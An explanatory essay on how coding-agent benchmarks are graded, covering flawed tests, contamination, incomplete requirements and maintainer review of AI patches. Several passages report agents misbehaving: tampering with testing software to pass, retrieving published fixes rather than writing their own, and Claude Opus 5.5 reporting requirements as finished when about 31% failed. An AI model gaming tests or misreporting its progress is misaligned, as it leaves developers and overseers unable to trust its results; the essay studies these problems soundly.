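One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The developers' fix happened to add a function called get_annotation, which the test file imports. An agent can make the diagrams show the types without writing a function of that name, but the test file then stops with an import error before checking any diagram.

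Tests can also check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. In one sympy task, the pull request fixed three separate issues with nthroot_mod, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Agents often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues, which they could not have learned about from the description, however carefully they read it.

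The 59.4% applies to the tasks OpenAI selected, not to Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures, so it was bound to find many of them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also makes the point that a selected sample can show how grading goes wrong, but estimating how often it does so across the benchmark requires a representative sample.

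If the engineers were right, the audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They assumed that the remaining tasks were sound.

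The two teams may have used different standards to separate hard tasks from unfair ones. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, yet they rejected 35% of the tasks they examined, while OpenAI rejected 59%. OpenAI used more reviewers and checked more tasks, so I would no longer treat 10% as an upper limit.

 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still cites the earlier estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

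Neither team was likely to find tests that are too lenient. A lenient test makes a task easier to pass, so most tasks with lenient tests would be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, which OpenAI did not audit.

### Contamination

If 82 tasks are nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions, an agent that relies only on the description and the code can't score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

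One explanation is that GPT-5.2 may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then looked for contamination systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests for each Verified task and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 varied its approach to draw out memorized details. Another model rated how much new information about the task each response contained, and a further one checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer.

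All three models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a Django fix had added, after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from an astronomy library word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI published only examples and didn't estimate the effect on scores. The effect is probably largest on tasks with unfair tests, because a model that has memorized the human fix can supply a name or feature that the issue leaves out. Contamination can therefore hide false rejections, and a rising score may partly reflect better recall.

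OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix several of these problems. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public set has 731 tasks, another 858 are kept private to check for overfitting, and 276 come from code that Scale bought from startups. The tasks are larger than those in Verified. The human fixes change 107 lines across four files on average, and the builders excluded any change of ten lines or fewer.

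To limit contamination, the team took the public and held-out tasks only from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, although a licence can't prevent it. To limit unfair rejections, they added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the function and class names that the tests require. In the pylint task, the agent would then have seen the name get_annotation.

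Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks but only 9.1% of the startup ones, and GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. Contamination might explain part of the gap, but the startups' code may be harder to work with.

Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the tasks too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. An automated filter examined all 731 tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two groups reviewed the flagged tasks. Coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

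The reviewers found four main types of flaw:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the prompt doesn't specify. These are the "narrow" tests of the earlier audit.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. The earlier audit called these tests "wide".
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. Benchmarks such as SWE-CoWork look for omissions more directly.
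- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these percentages describe the whole public set, since the filter covered every task. They could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. They could also be too high, because the engineers saw only suspicious tasks and it is unknown how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. The engineers formed a view of each task before reading the automated analysis, which reduces this risk somewhat. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

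Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that solves 80.3% of the 731 tasks has solved about 587, but only 531 are sound by the lower count of broken tasks. At least 56 of its passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those tasks have lenient tests, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Some agents also retrieved published fixes instead of writing their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for this reason.

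OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically to test models, instead of taking tasks from old pull requests.

### DeepSWE and its comparison with Pro

Datacurve released the DeepSWE benchmark in May 2026. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does rather than how the agent implemented it. The solutions were never contributed to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

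Datacurve also compared its graders with Pro's. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Based on those judgments, Pro's graders accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's graders.

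The 24% is a share of all trials, not just of the right patches. The judge and the grader disagreed in about 32% of the Pro trials and 1.4% of the DeepSWE trials, and each rate is roughly the sum of the two figures for that benchmark. If 24% were a share of right patches and 8.5% a share of wrong ones, the overall disagreement rate would be an average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

The comparison should be treated with caution, partly because the judge can make mistakes. When it misjudges a patch that the grader marked correctly, the grader appears to be wrong. Datacurve also wrote one of the two benchmarks, and its business is producing training data for coding models, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). Still, OpenAI's engineers found many unfair tests in Pro by a different method, so the finding that Pro often rejects correct patches is believable. The near-perfect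 figures for DeepSWE have less independent support.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each reference solution through its own grader, a simple check that needs no judge. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked software that the graders needed. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could have been a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in outside software since Datacurve built the task. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so Datacurve's comparison may not have included any of them.

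In June, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which removed unreliable tests and repaired some tasks affected by changes in outside software. It also began running the tests in a fresh environment, so an agent could no longer pass by tampering with the testing software. Most scores moved by a few points. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting fell from 70% to 67%, for example, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

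Hand-written graders can make mistakes. In *Veritas* (2026), an agent read the source code of graders and wrote solutions designed to expose their errors. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, 27 of the 82 graders examined accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. This kind of search finds graders that can fail but doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary attempts.

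### Correcting a score for grader errors

Suppose an agent really solves a share p of its tasks. The grader rejects a share r of the right solutions and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and the grader rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts 8.5% of incorrect ones, the agent's measured score is 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085 = 0.49, or 49%. False rejections lower the score by 14.4 percentage points, and false acceptances raise it by 3.4.

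Datacurve's figures are shares of all trials, so the score is simply the true rate minus 24 points plus 8.5 points. A true rate of 60% would give a score of 44.5%. The grader would then reject 40% of the right solutions (24 out of 60) and accept about 21% of the wrong ones (8.5 out of 40). Misreading Datacurve's figures as shares of the right and wrong solutions would change the score by 4.5 points.

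Wang and colleagues' 11% is the share of passing patches that were wrong. The three agents scored 58.5% on average, so wrong patches inflated their scores by an average of about 6.4 points. This figure doesn't account for correct patches that failed.

If r and a are known, we can also work backwards from a score to the true rate:

p = (score − a) / (1 − r − a)

For the first example, this gives (0.49 − 0.085) / 0.675 = 0.60. If the grader makes errors at the same rates for two agents, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 0.675. A true gap of 10 points then shrinks to 6.75 points, but the better agent stays ahead.

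The grading error rates probably differ between agents. An agent that has memorized the human fix will pass narrow tests that reject another agent's equally good solution, and one that makes unnecessary changes may produce more faults that the tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the agent LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points on Verified, but by only 2.2 points once they removed every patch that behaved differently from the human fix. Many of the removed patches may have been correct, so the smaller gap is not a corrected result either. Correcting the scores would require estimating how often the tests reject each agent's correct patches and accept its faulty ones, using a random sample of that agent's patches that includes those that failed.

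## Tests of whether the whole request was carried out

A benchmark that only marks each task as solved or unsolved doesn't show how much of an unsolved task the agent completed. Several newer benchmarks therefore test each requirement in a request separately, and report both the share of requirements met and the share of tasks fully completed. The second figure is usually much lower.

"Complete" has a stricter meaning in these benchmarks than in the definition given earlier. A task counts as complete only if everything requested is there and works, because a test fails both when the code gets a requirement wrong and when it leaves the requirement out.

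### How small gaps add up

If a request has ten requirements and an agent meets each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the probability for each requirement is 0.80, the chance falls to about 11%. To fully meet 90% of such requests, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

In practice, failures are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the format of its input may fail all ten requirements at once. When failures are concentrated in a few tasks like this, the agent completes more of the others. In the extreme case, it meets either all of a task's requirements or none, and its completion rate equals its success rate on single requirements. If each task instead has one requirement that is much harder than the rest, the agent completes fewer tasks than it would if failures were independent.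 For example, an agent that always meets nine requirements and meets the tenth half the time still averages 95%, but it completes only half its tasks.

| Each of ten requirements met, on average | Tasks completed if failures never coincide | If failures are independent | If failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 0% | 11% | 80% |

In real results, missed requirements cluster somewhat in the same tasks. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, with about five requirements each. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the requirements and completed 67% of the tasks. If it had missed requirements independently of one another, it would have completed roughly 54% of the tasks.

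The two measures can also rank models differently. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 44 of 61 tasks, one more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But DeepSeek satisfied 86.5% of groups of requirements on average, compared with 82.2% for Astra. A lead of one task means little, so a developer who can finish the remaining work by hand might reasonably prefer DeepSeek.

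Requiring every test to pass can be harsh. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 13 hours on software for TOML, a format for configuration files. Its code passed 718 of 733 tests, but the task counted as failed. The code's usefulness depends on what the other 15 tests checked, since mishandling a rare date format matters less than crashing on ordinary files.

This kind of scoring also magnifies errors in the tests. If 1% of tests unfairly reject correct code, and each task has 30 tests that err independently, then about 26% of tasks contain at least one unfair test. A low completion rate could therefore be partly due to faulty tests.

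### SWE-CoWork

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) tests agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only some of the requirements. Its 101 assignments cover 11 programming languages, and each uses a different real repository.

In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours to finish. It can read a project board, documents, chat histories and old merge requests, and it can message colleagues. On average, six colleagues hold the decisive requirements. Some documents describe designs the company has long since rejected, according to Antipov (2026) in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*, and colleagues may redirect a question or put off answering it.

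The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, far more than those in SWE-Bench Pro. An assignment counts as complete only if the new features pass all their hidden tests and everything that already worked still works.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

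Lei and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving, this time giving them all the requirements at the start. Both models' pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but neither completed more assignments than before. The experiment could easily have missed a small improvement because the models completed so few assignments to begin with. Still, both left most of the assignments unfinished even with all the requirements, so asking better questions would not have been enough to complete them.

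Lei and colleagues also examined the runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that it lost requirements at every stage. It addressed its first question on a subject to the right colleague 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait in 450 cases, and in 153 of them it never followed up. Of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent already knew about. In 49 runs, it stopped while part of the assignment was still open.

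Opus also reported its progress inaccurately. It listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. In one project, it marked the work as done while its notes still listed eight unresolved tasks. Inaccurate reports may be worse for a developer than the omissions, because an accurate report would at least show what remains to be done.

These findings have limits. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated all the colleagues, and real ones might be more or less forthcoming. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, and the detailed analysis covers only one model. Faulty tests might also have caused some of the 255 failures, which an audit like OpenAI's of SWE-Bench Pro could reveal.

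A newer result suggests that the best models can handle long assignments with scattered responsibilities. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 working days in an office with 15 colleagues and a company handbook. A day counts as solved only if the agent carries out every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20%. ORGWorld tests office work rather than programming, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 would do on SWE-CoWork.

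### Paid jobs and whole applications

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) was an earlier attempt to grade finished work. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it contains more than 1,400 real Upwork tasks with total payouts of $1 million, and the leading models of the time could not solve most of the tasks. They come from the code of Expensify, an expense-management company.

SWE-Lancer's coding tasks use end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application much as a user would. For the bookings function, such a test might open the calendar, enter two overlapping bookings and check that a single block appears. This would catch an omission that unit tests miss, such as when the agent writes a correct merging function but never connects it to the calendar. It also lets the agent choose its own function names.

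The benchmark also weights tasks by what the client paid. A model earns the full price of a task if it solves it and nothing otherwise. A model that completes nine $100 repairs but fails to build an $8,100 feature has solved 90% of the tasks but earned only 10% of the money. Payment weighting stops a model from getting a high score on small repairs alone. However, a few expensive tasks can dominate the total, and prices depend on urgency and the state of the freelance market as well as the amount of work.

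Other benchmarks have models build entire applications. Pan and colleagues' 38 projects, described earlier, have about 11 functional tests each, and none of the 16 models passed more than 45% of the tests on average. The share of applications that worked in full can't have been higher than that, and was probably much lower. The models worked in a single pass, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can test and repair their work.

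SWE-Clar's agents can do both, and they build new software instead of repairing old code. The nine models completed between 39% and 67% of the tasks. Each original job had paid at least $4,000, while GPT-6 Astra's share of the work cost $5.39 per task in model calls. However, the benchmark leaves out parts of the original jobs, such as deployment and work requiring access to a client's accounts. It also excludes design work that is hard to test.

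Li and colleagues tried to avoid the unfair tests found in SWE-bench by checking that each task's tests accepted both the reference solution and a second correct solution written differently, and rejected a solution with one deliberate fault. However, GPT-6 Astra helped write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models if the tests reflect how it interprets requests.

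### Requests with information missing

The booking request didn't specify whether to merge bookings when one ends exactly as the next begins, so a careful agent might ask. Researchers usually test for this by taking a clear request, removing part of it or making it vague, and checking whether the model notices.

*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) rewrote HumanEval problems by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) defines a description as ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it doesn't define a response to every possible kind of input. Almost all everyday requests are incomplete by this definition, so a model that asked about every gap would be exhausting to work with.

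Deciding which requests should prompt a question is also hard. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that some HumanEvalComm descriptions still contained enough information for a model to proceed without asking. This made models seem less willing to ask than they were, and a second version of the benchmark corrects the wording.

Later benchmarks are larger or grade more than whether the model asked for clarification. *ClarEval* (2026) alters each of 750 problems in three ways, giving 2,250 tasks. One alteration deletes the goal and leaves only the context, and another deletes every mention of certain premises. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores the quality and efficiency of the model's questions as well as the final code. These benchmarks all alter existing programming problems, so a model that remembers the original can supply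 the missing part without asking.

SWE-Clar starts with incomplete requests. The agent first questions a client simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements but reveals only what the agent asks about. A separate run of Luna checks each reply before the agent sees it. When the agent decides it has enough information, the conversation ends and it writes the software. Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models without the client, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

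| | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks completed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks completed | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Here, unlike in SWE-CoWork, agents finished far more tasks when they had the complete requirements. Task size probably explains much of this difference. When a task has only five requirements, an agent often needs just one more fact to finish it. SWE-CoWork's assignments are much larger, so an agent that learns one more requirement will usually still fail several others.

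The timing of the information also matters, though the evidence is mixed. When Li and colleagues let the same two models keep asking questions while they coded, completion fell to 26% for Luna and 13% for Flash. The models may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. But in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of the 61 tasks when the requirements arrived in stages and 36 when it received them all at once. The agents in that benchmark didn't have to work out what to ask, and Astra is a stronger model than Luna or Flash, so either difference could explain the contrast.

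### Stubs and silent omissions

An agent can correctly answer questions about a requirement and still write code that doesn't meet it. Li and colleagues gave each model a separate quiz on what the client wanted. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, depending on the model, the quiz answer was correct but the code failed the tests. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its code first converted every input into a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of an error.

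Nothing in that program's output would alert a user to the problem. A stub, which is a placeholder for code that somebody still has to write, can be just as quiet:

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    return bookings
```

This function has the right name, runs without errors and returns the right answer for an empty list. It has no branches or loops, and a program that counts complicated or suspicious constructions would find almost nothing.

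Such tools can therefore give unfinished code a good score. Pan and colleagues' score for non-functional quality is

0.36 · maintainability + 0.24 · security + 0.16 · robustness + 0.12 · efficiency + 0.12 · resource use

The maintainability score is x / (1 + x), where x is the generated code's score on an index of structural simplicity divided by the reference project's score. The generated code gets full marks for security if it has no more high-risk warnings than the reference project.

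If the reference project scores 50 on the simplicity index and a model delivers only stubs, which score 100, the ratio is 2. The stubs then get 0.67 for maintainability and 1 for security, for a total of 0.48 even if they get zero for everything else. The reference project would get only 0.5 for maintainability and 0.82 in total. Pan and colleagues report functional correctness separately, which would reveal that the stubs don't work, but anyone who looked only at the maintainability figures would rank the stubs above the finished project.

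In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs by 73 models. They point out that wrong solutions can look short and simple because they lack necessary steps or branches. To try to account for this, they also separately analysed the programs that had passed their tests, and counted problems per 100 lines of code as well as in total.

Counting problems per 100 lines corrects for length but not for omissions, because a stub with no problems still scores zero. Looking only at programs that passed their tests helps more, but it depends on what the tests check. The original bookings function passes both of its tests without rejecting backwards bookings, so it would count as correct. It would also look simpler than a version that rejects them, because it does less.

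### Guessing, inferring and asking

A benchmark can fairly test unstated requirements only if the agent has some way to find out what they are. Such tests are often defended on the grounds that clients rarely write complete specifications, and expect a professional to infer what is obvious and ask about the rest. In SWE-bench the agent has nobody to ask, so the over-wide tests, which check for more than the task states, can fairly be criticised for rewarding lucky guesses.

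Guessing at unstated requirements can't explain most of the failures in SWE-CoWork, since the two models that received every requirement still left nearly all the assignments unfinished. Guessing matters more in SWE-Clar, where Luna met only 37.5% of the requirements when it had to rely on the initial request and the supplied files. A low score under those conditions mostly shows that the request was incomplete.

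When a client is available, the agents share the responsibility. They typically ended the conversation after getting full details of only a third to a half of the requirements missing from the request. They inferred many of the others, as GPT-6 Astra must have done to meet 88.5% of all requirements. A human client might have volunteered more than the simulated one, so the benchmark may be somewhat harder than the original jobs in this respect.

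Clients don't always have an answer, either. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) instruct the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* to act like a busy colleague who dislikes long interviews. If the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the user answers only one or tells it to slow down. If it asks about an implementation detail the user doesn't care about, the user replies with something like "your call".

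How a test should treat an unstated requirement therefore depends on what the agent could have inferred or learned by asking. A test can fairly check that a function for merging bookings handles them in any order, because a competent programmer would infer this. It can also require the function to merge touching bookings, if the developer wants this and would have said so when asked. If the developer would have left the choice to the agent, the test should accept both versions.

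## Review by maintainers of code that passed its tests

A maintainer who reviews a pull request checks more than whether the code works. A maintainer reviewing the bookings function might ask whether the project already has something similar, whether the change comes with its own tests, and whether the next person to edit the file will understand it. Some researchers study these judgments by asking reviewers to assess AI-written patches that nobody will merge. Others tally the outcomes of pull requests that agents opened in real projects.

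### METR's pilot

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares test results with manual review on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them.

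METR's staff then checked 15 of the agent's pull requests, each addressing a different issue, for five kinds of problem and judged that none was ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent's own tests inadequate | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
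| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems. Apart from faulty functionality, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, although four passing runs are too few to conclude much from.

Code that isn't ready to merge can still save work. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four passing pull requests, about a third of the original developers' average time. The estimate is a rough guess by people who don't maintain either project. Both projects have very high standards for documentation and testing, so the same code might have been good enough elsewhere.

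### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the reviewers maintained scikit-learn, one maintained the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintained the testing tool pytest. The AI patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human patches were the original fixes, which the projects had already merged.

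METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. It didn't tell the reviewers who or what had written a patch, though they might have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style. Reviewers either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which was a considerable concession to the agents because inadequate tests had counted against all four passing runs in the pilot.

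A patch counted as a success only if it passed SWE-bench's tests and the maintainer accepted it. METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid solution for only one issue. But METR had not chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit later found serious flaws in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the assumption may somewhat understate the agents' success rate.

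The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR treats 68% as the best result that any author could expect from these reviewers, and divides every acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

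The adjustment is exact only if reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share b of bad patches, the share of good ones is (0.34 − b) / (0.68 − b). With b at 10%, that gives 41% instead of 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. It could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so a score of 34% could adjust to anything from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If the reviewers recognised some of the old fixes and accepted them for that reason, the baseline is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low.

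After the adjustment, acceptance by maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These two figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By this calculation, about four in ten passing patches would not have been merged even with more consistent reviewers. METR's own summary gives the share as "roughly half". The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

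The maintainers rejected a much larger share of passing patches than the 11% to 20% that researchers had judged wrong by running more tests, partly because maintainers also reject working code. Their reasons fell into three main groups: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

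The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

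Test scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this is only weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow.

METR also converted both kinds of score into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. The exact figures are unreliable because Verified has too few long tasks to estimate them precisely.

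The agents had one attempt each and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. AI-written code is often revised too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Hassan, 2025) examined 567 pull requests written with the coding agent Claude Code and reported that 45.1% needed further changes. METR's reviewers also had no automated checks, because these no longer worked on the old versions of the projects.

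METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed.

### Developers' preferences between programs

METR's main analysis covers only patches that had passed all their tests, whereas Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, asked developers to compare programs that had passed different numbers of tests. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each build a program three times that works out an evolutionary tree from the DNA of several species. They ran seven tests and an automatic quality checker on each program. Ten developers then responded to an online survey that asked them to review one program per model.

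The quality checker gave all nine programs its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability. Of the three programs in the survey, DeepSeek's had passed five tests, GPT-4.1's four and Claude's two. Yet six developers said they would rather work on Claude's program, four chose DeepSeek's, and nobody chose GPT-4.1's. Developers complained that GPT-4.1's code had poor comments, a chaotic structure and fixed values where there should have been settings.

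The six-to-four split means little, since ten coin tosses come out at least that uneven about three times in four. The unanimous rejection of GPT-4.1's program is more informative, because that program had passed twice as many tests as Claude's. The tests may not have measured correctness well, though. Every program failed the same two of the seven tests, apparently because the prompts left out details that those two relied on. Seven of the nine programs also didn't run until Szych and Schwerk repaired them, so a developer using the models directly might have formed a different opinion.

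### How FrontierCode turns review into a grader

Human reviewers have to start again with each new model. FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026, instead has maintainers write down their standards once, so that a grader can apply them to any patch. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task.

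Every task has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Some are blocking, meaning the maintainer would insist on them before merging. Failing the others, such as those on readability, wouldn't necessarily prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check whether the patch works, and the project's own commands check that it builds and follows the style rules. A language model assesses qualities such as readability. Three other methods are less common:

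- **Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code.** The tests must fail there. Suppose the issue is that the bookings function loses an hour when bookings arrive out of order. A test that uses [(1,3),(2,5)] passes on the old code, so it provides no evidence that the agent fixed anything. A test that uses [(2,5),(1,3)] fails on the old code, as it should.
- **Limiting the scope of the change.** The maintainer can specify which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may change. A language model can check finer limits, such as whether the edits stay within one function.
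- **Adapting tests to valid alternatives.** A language model adjusts the tests, or the code around them, to fit names and wording that the agent chose. In the pylint task described earlier, this could have saved a correct patch that lacked a function called get_annotation.

The first method is weaker for new features, because any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code, even if the test checks nothing about the result. Such tests are a concern because *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. The third method could hide a real fault if the model adapts a test too loosely.

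To find such errors, each task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to get it past the grader, then writes a valid but unusual solution and checks that the grader accepts it. Cognition advertises an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the announcement the 81% refers to misclassifications in general, which would include correct patches that the grader rejects.

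One task shows how strict the blocking criteria can be. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING for a C++ project and use it for every warning the program prints. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the usual channel for such messages. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly handled them like this (the messages here are invented):

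```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the labels.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

The second line writes directly to standard error instead of using the new function. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output can detect the difference. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of the warning will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero.

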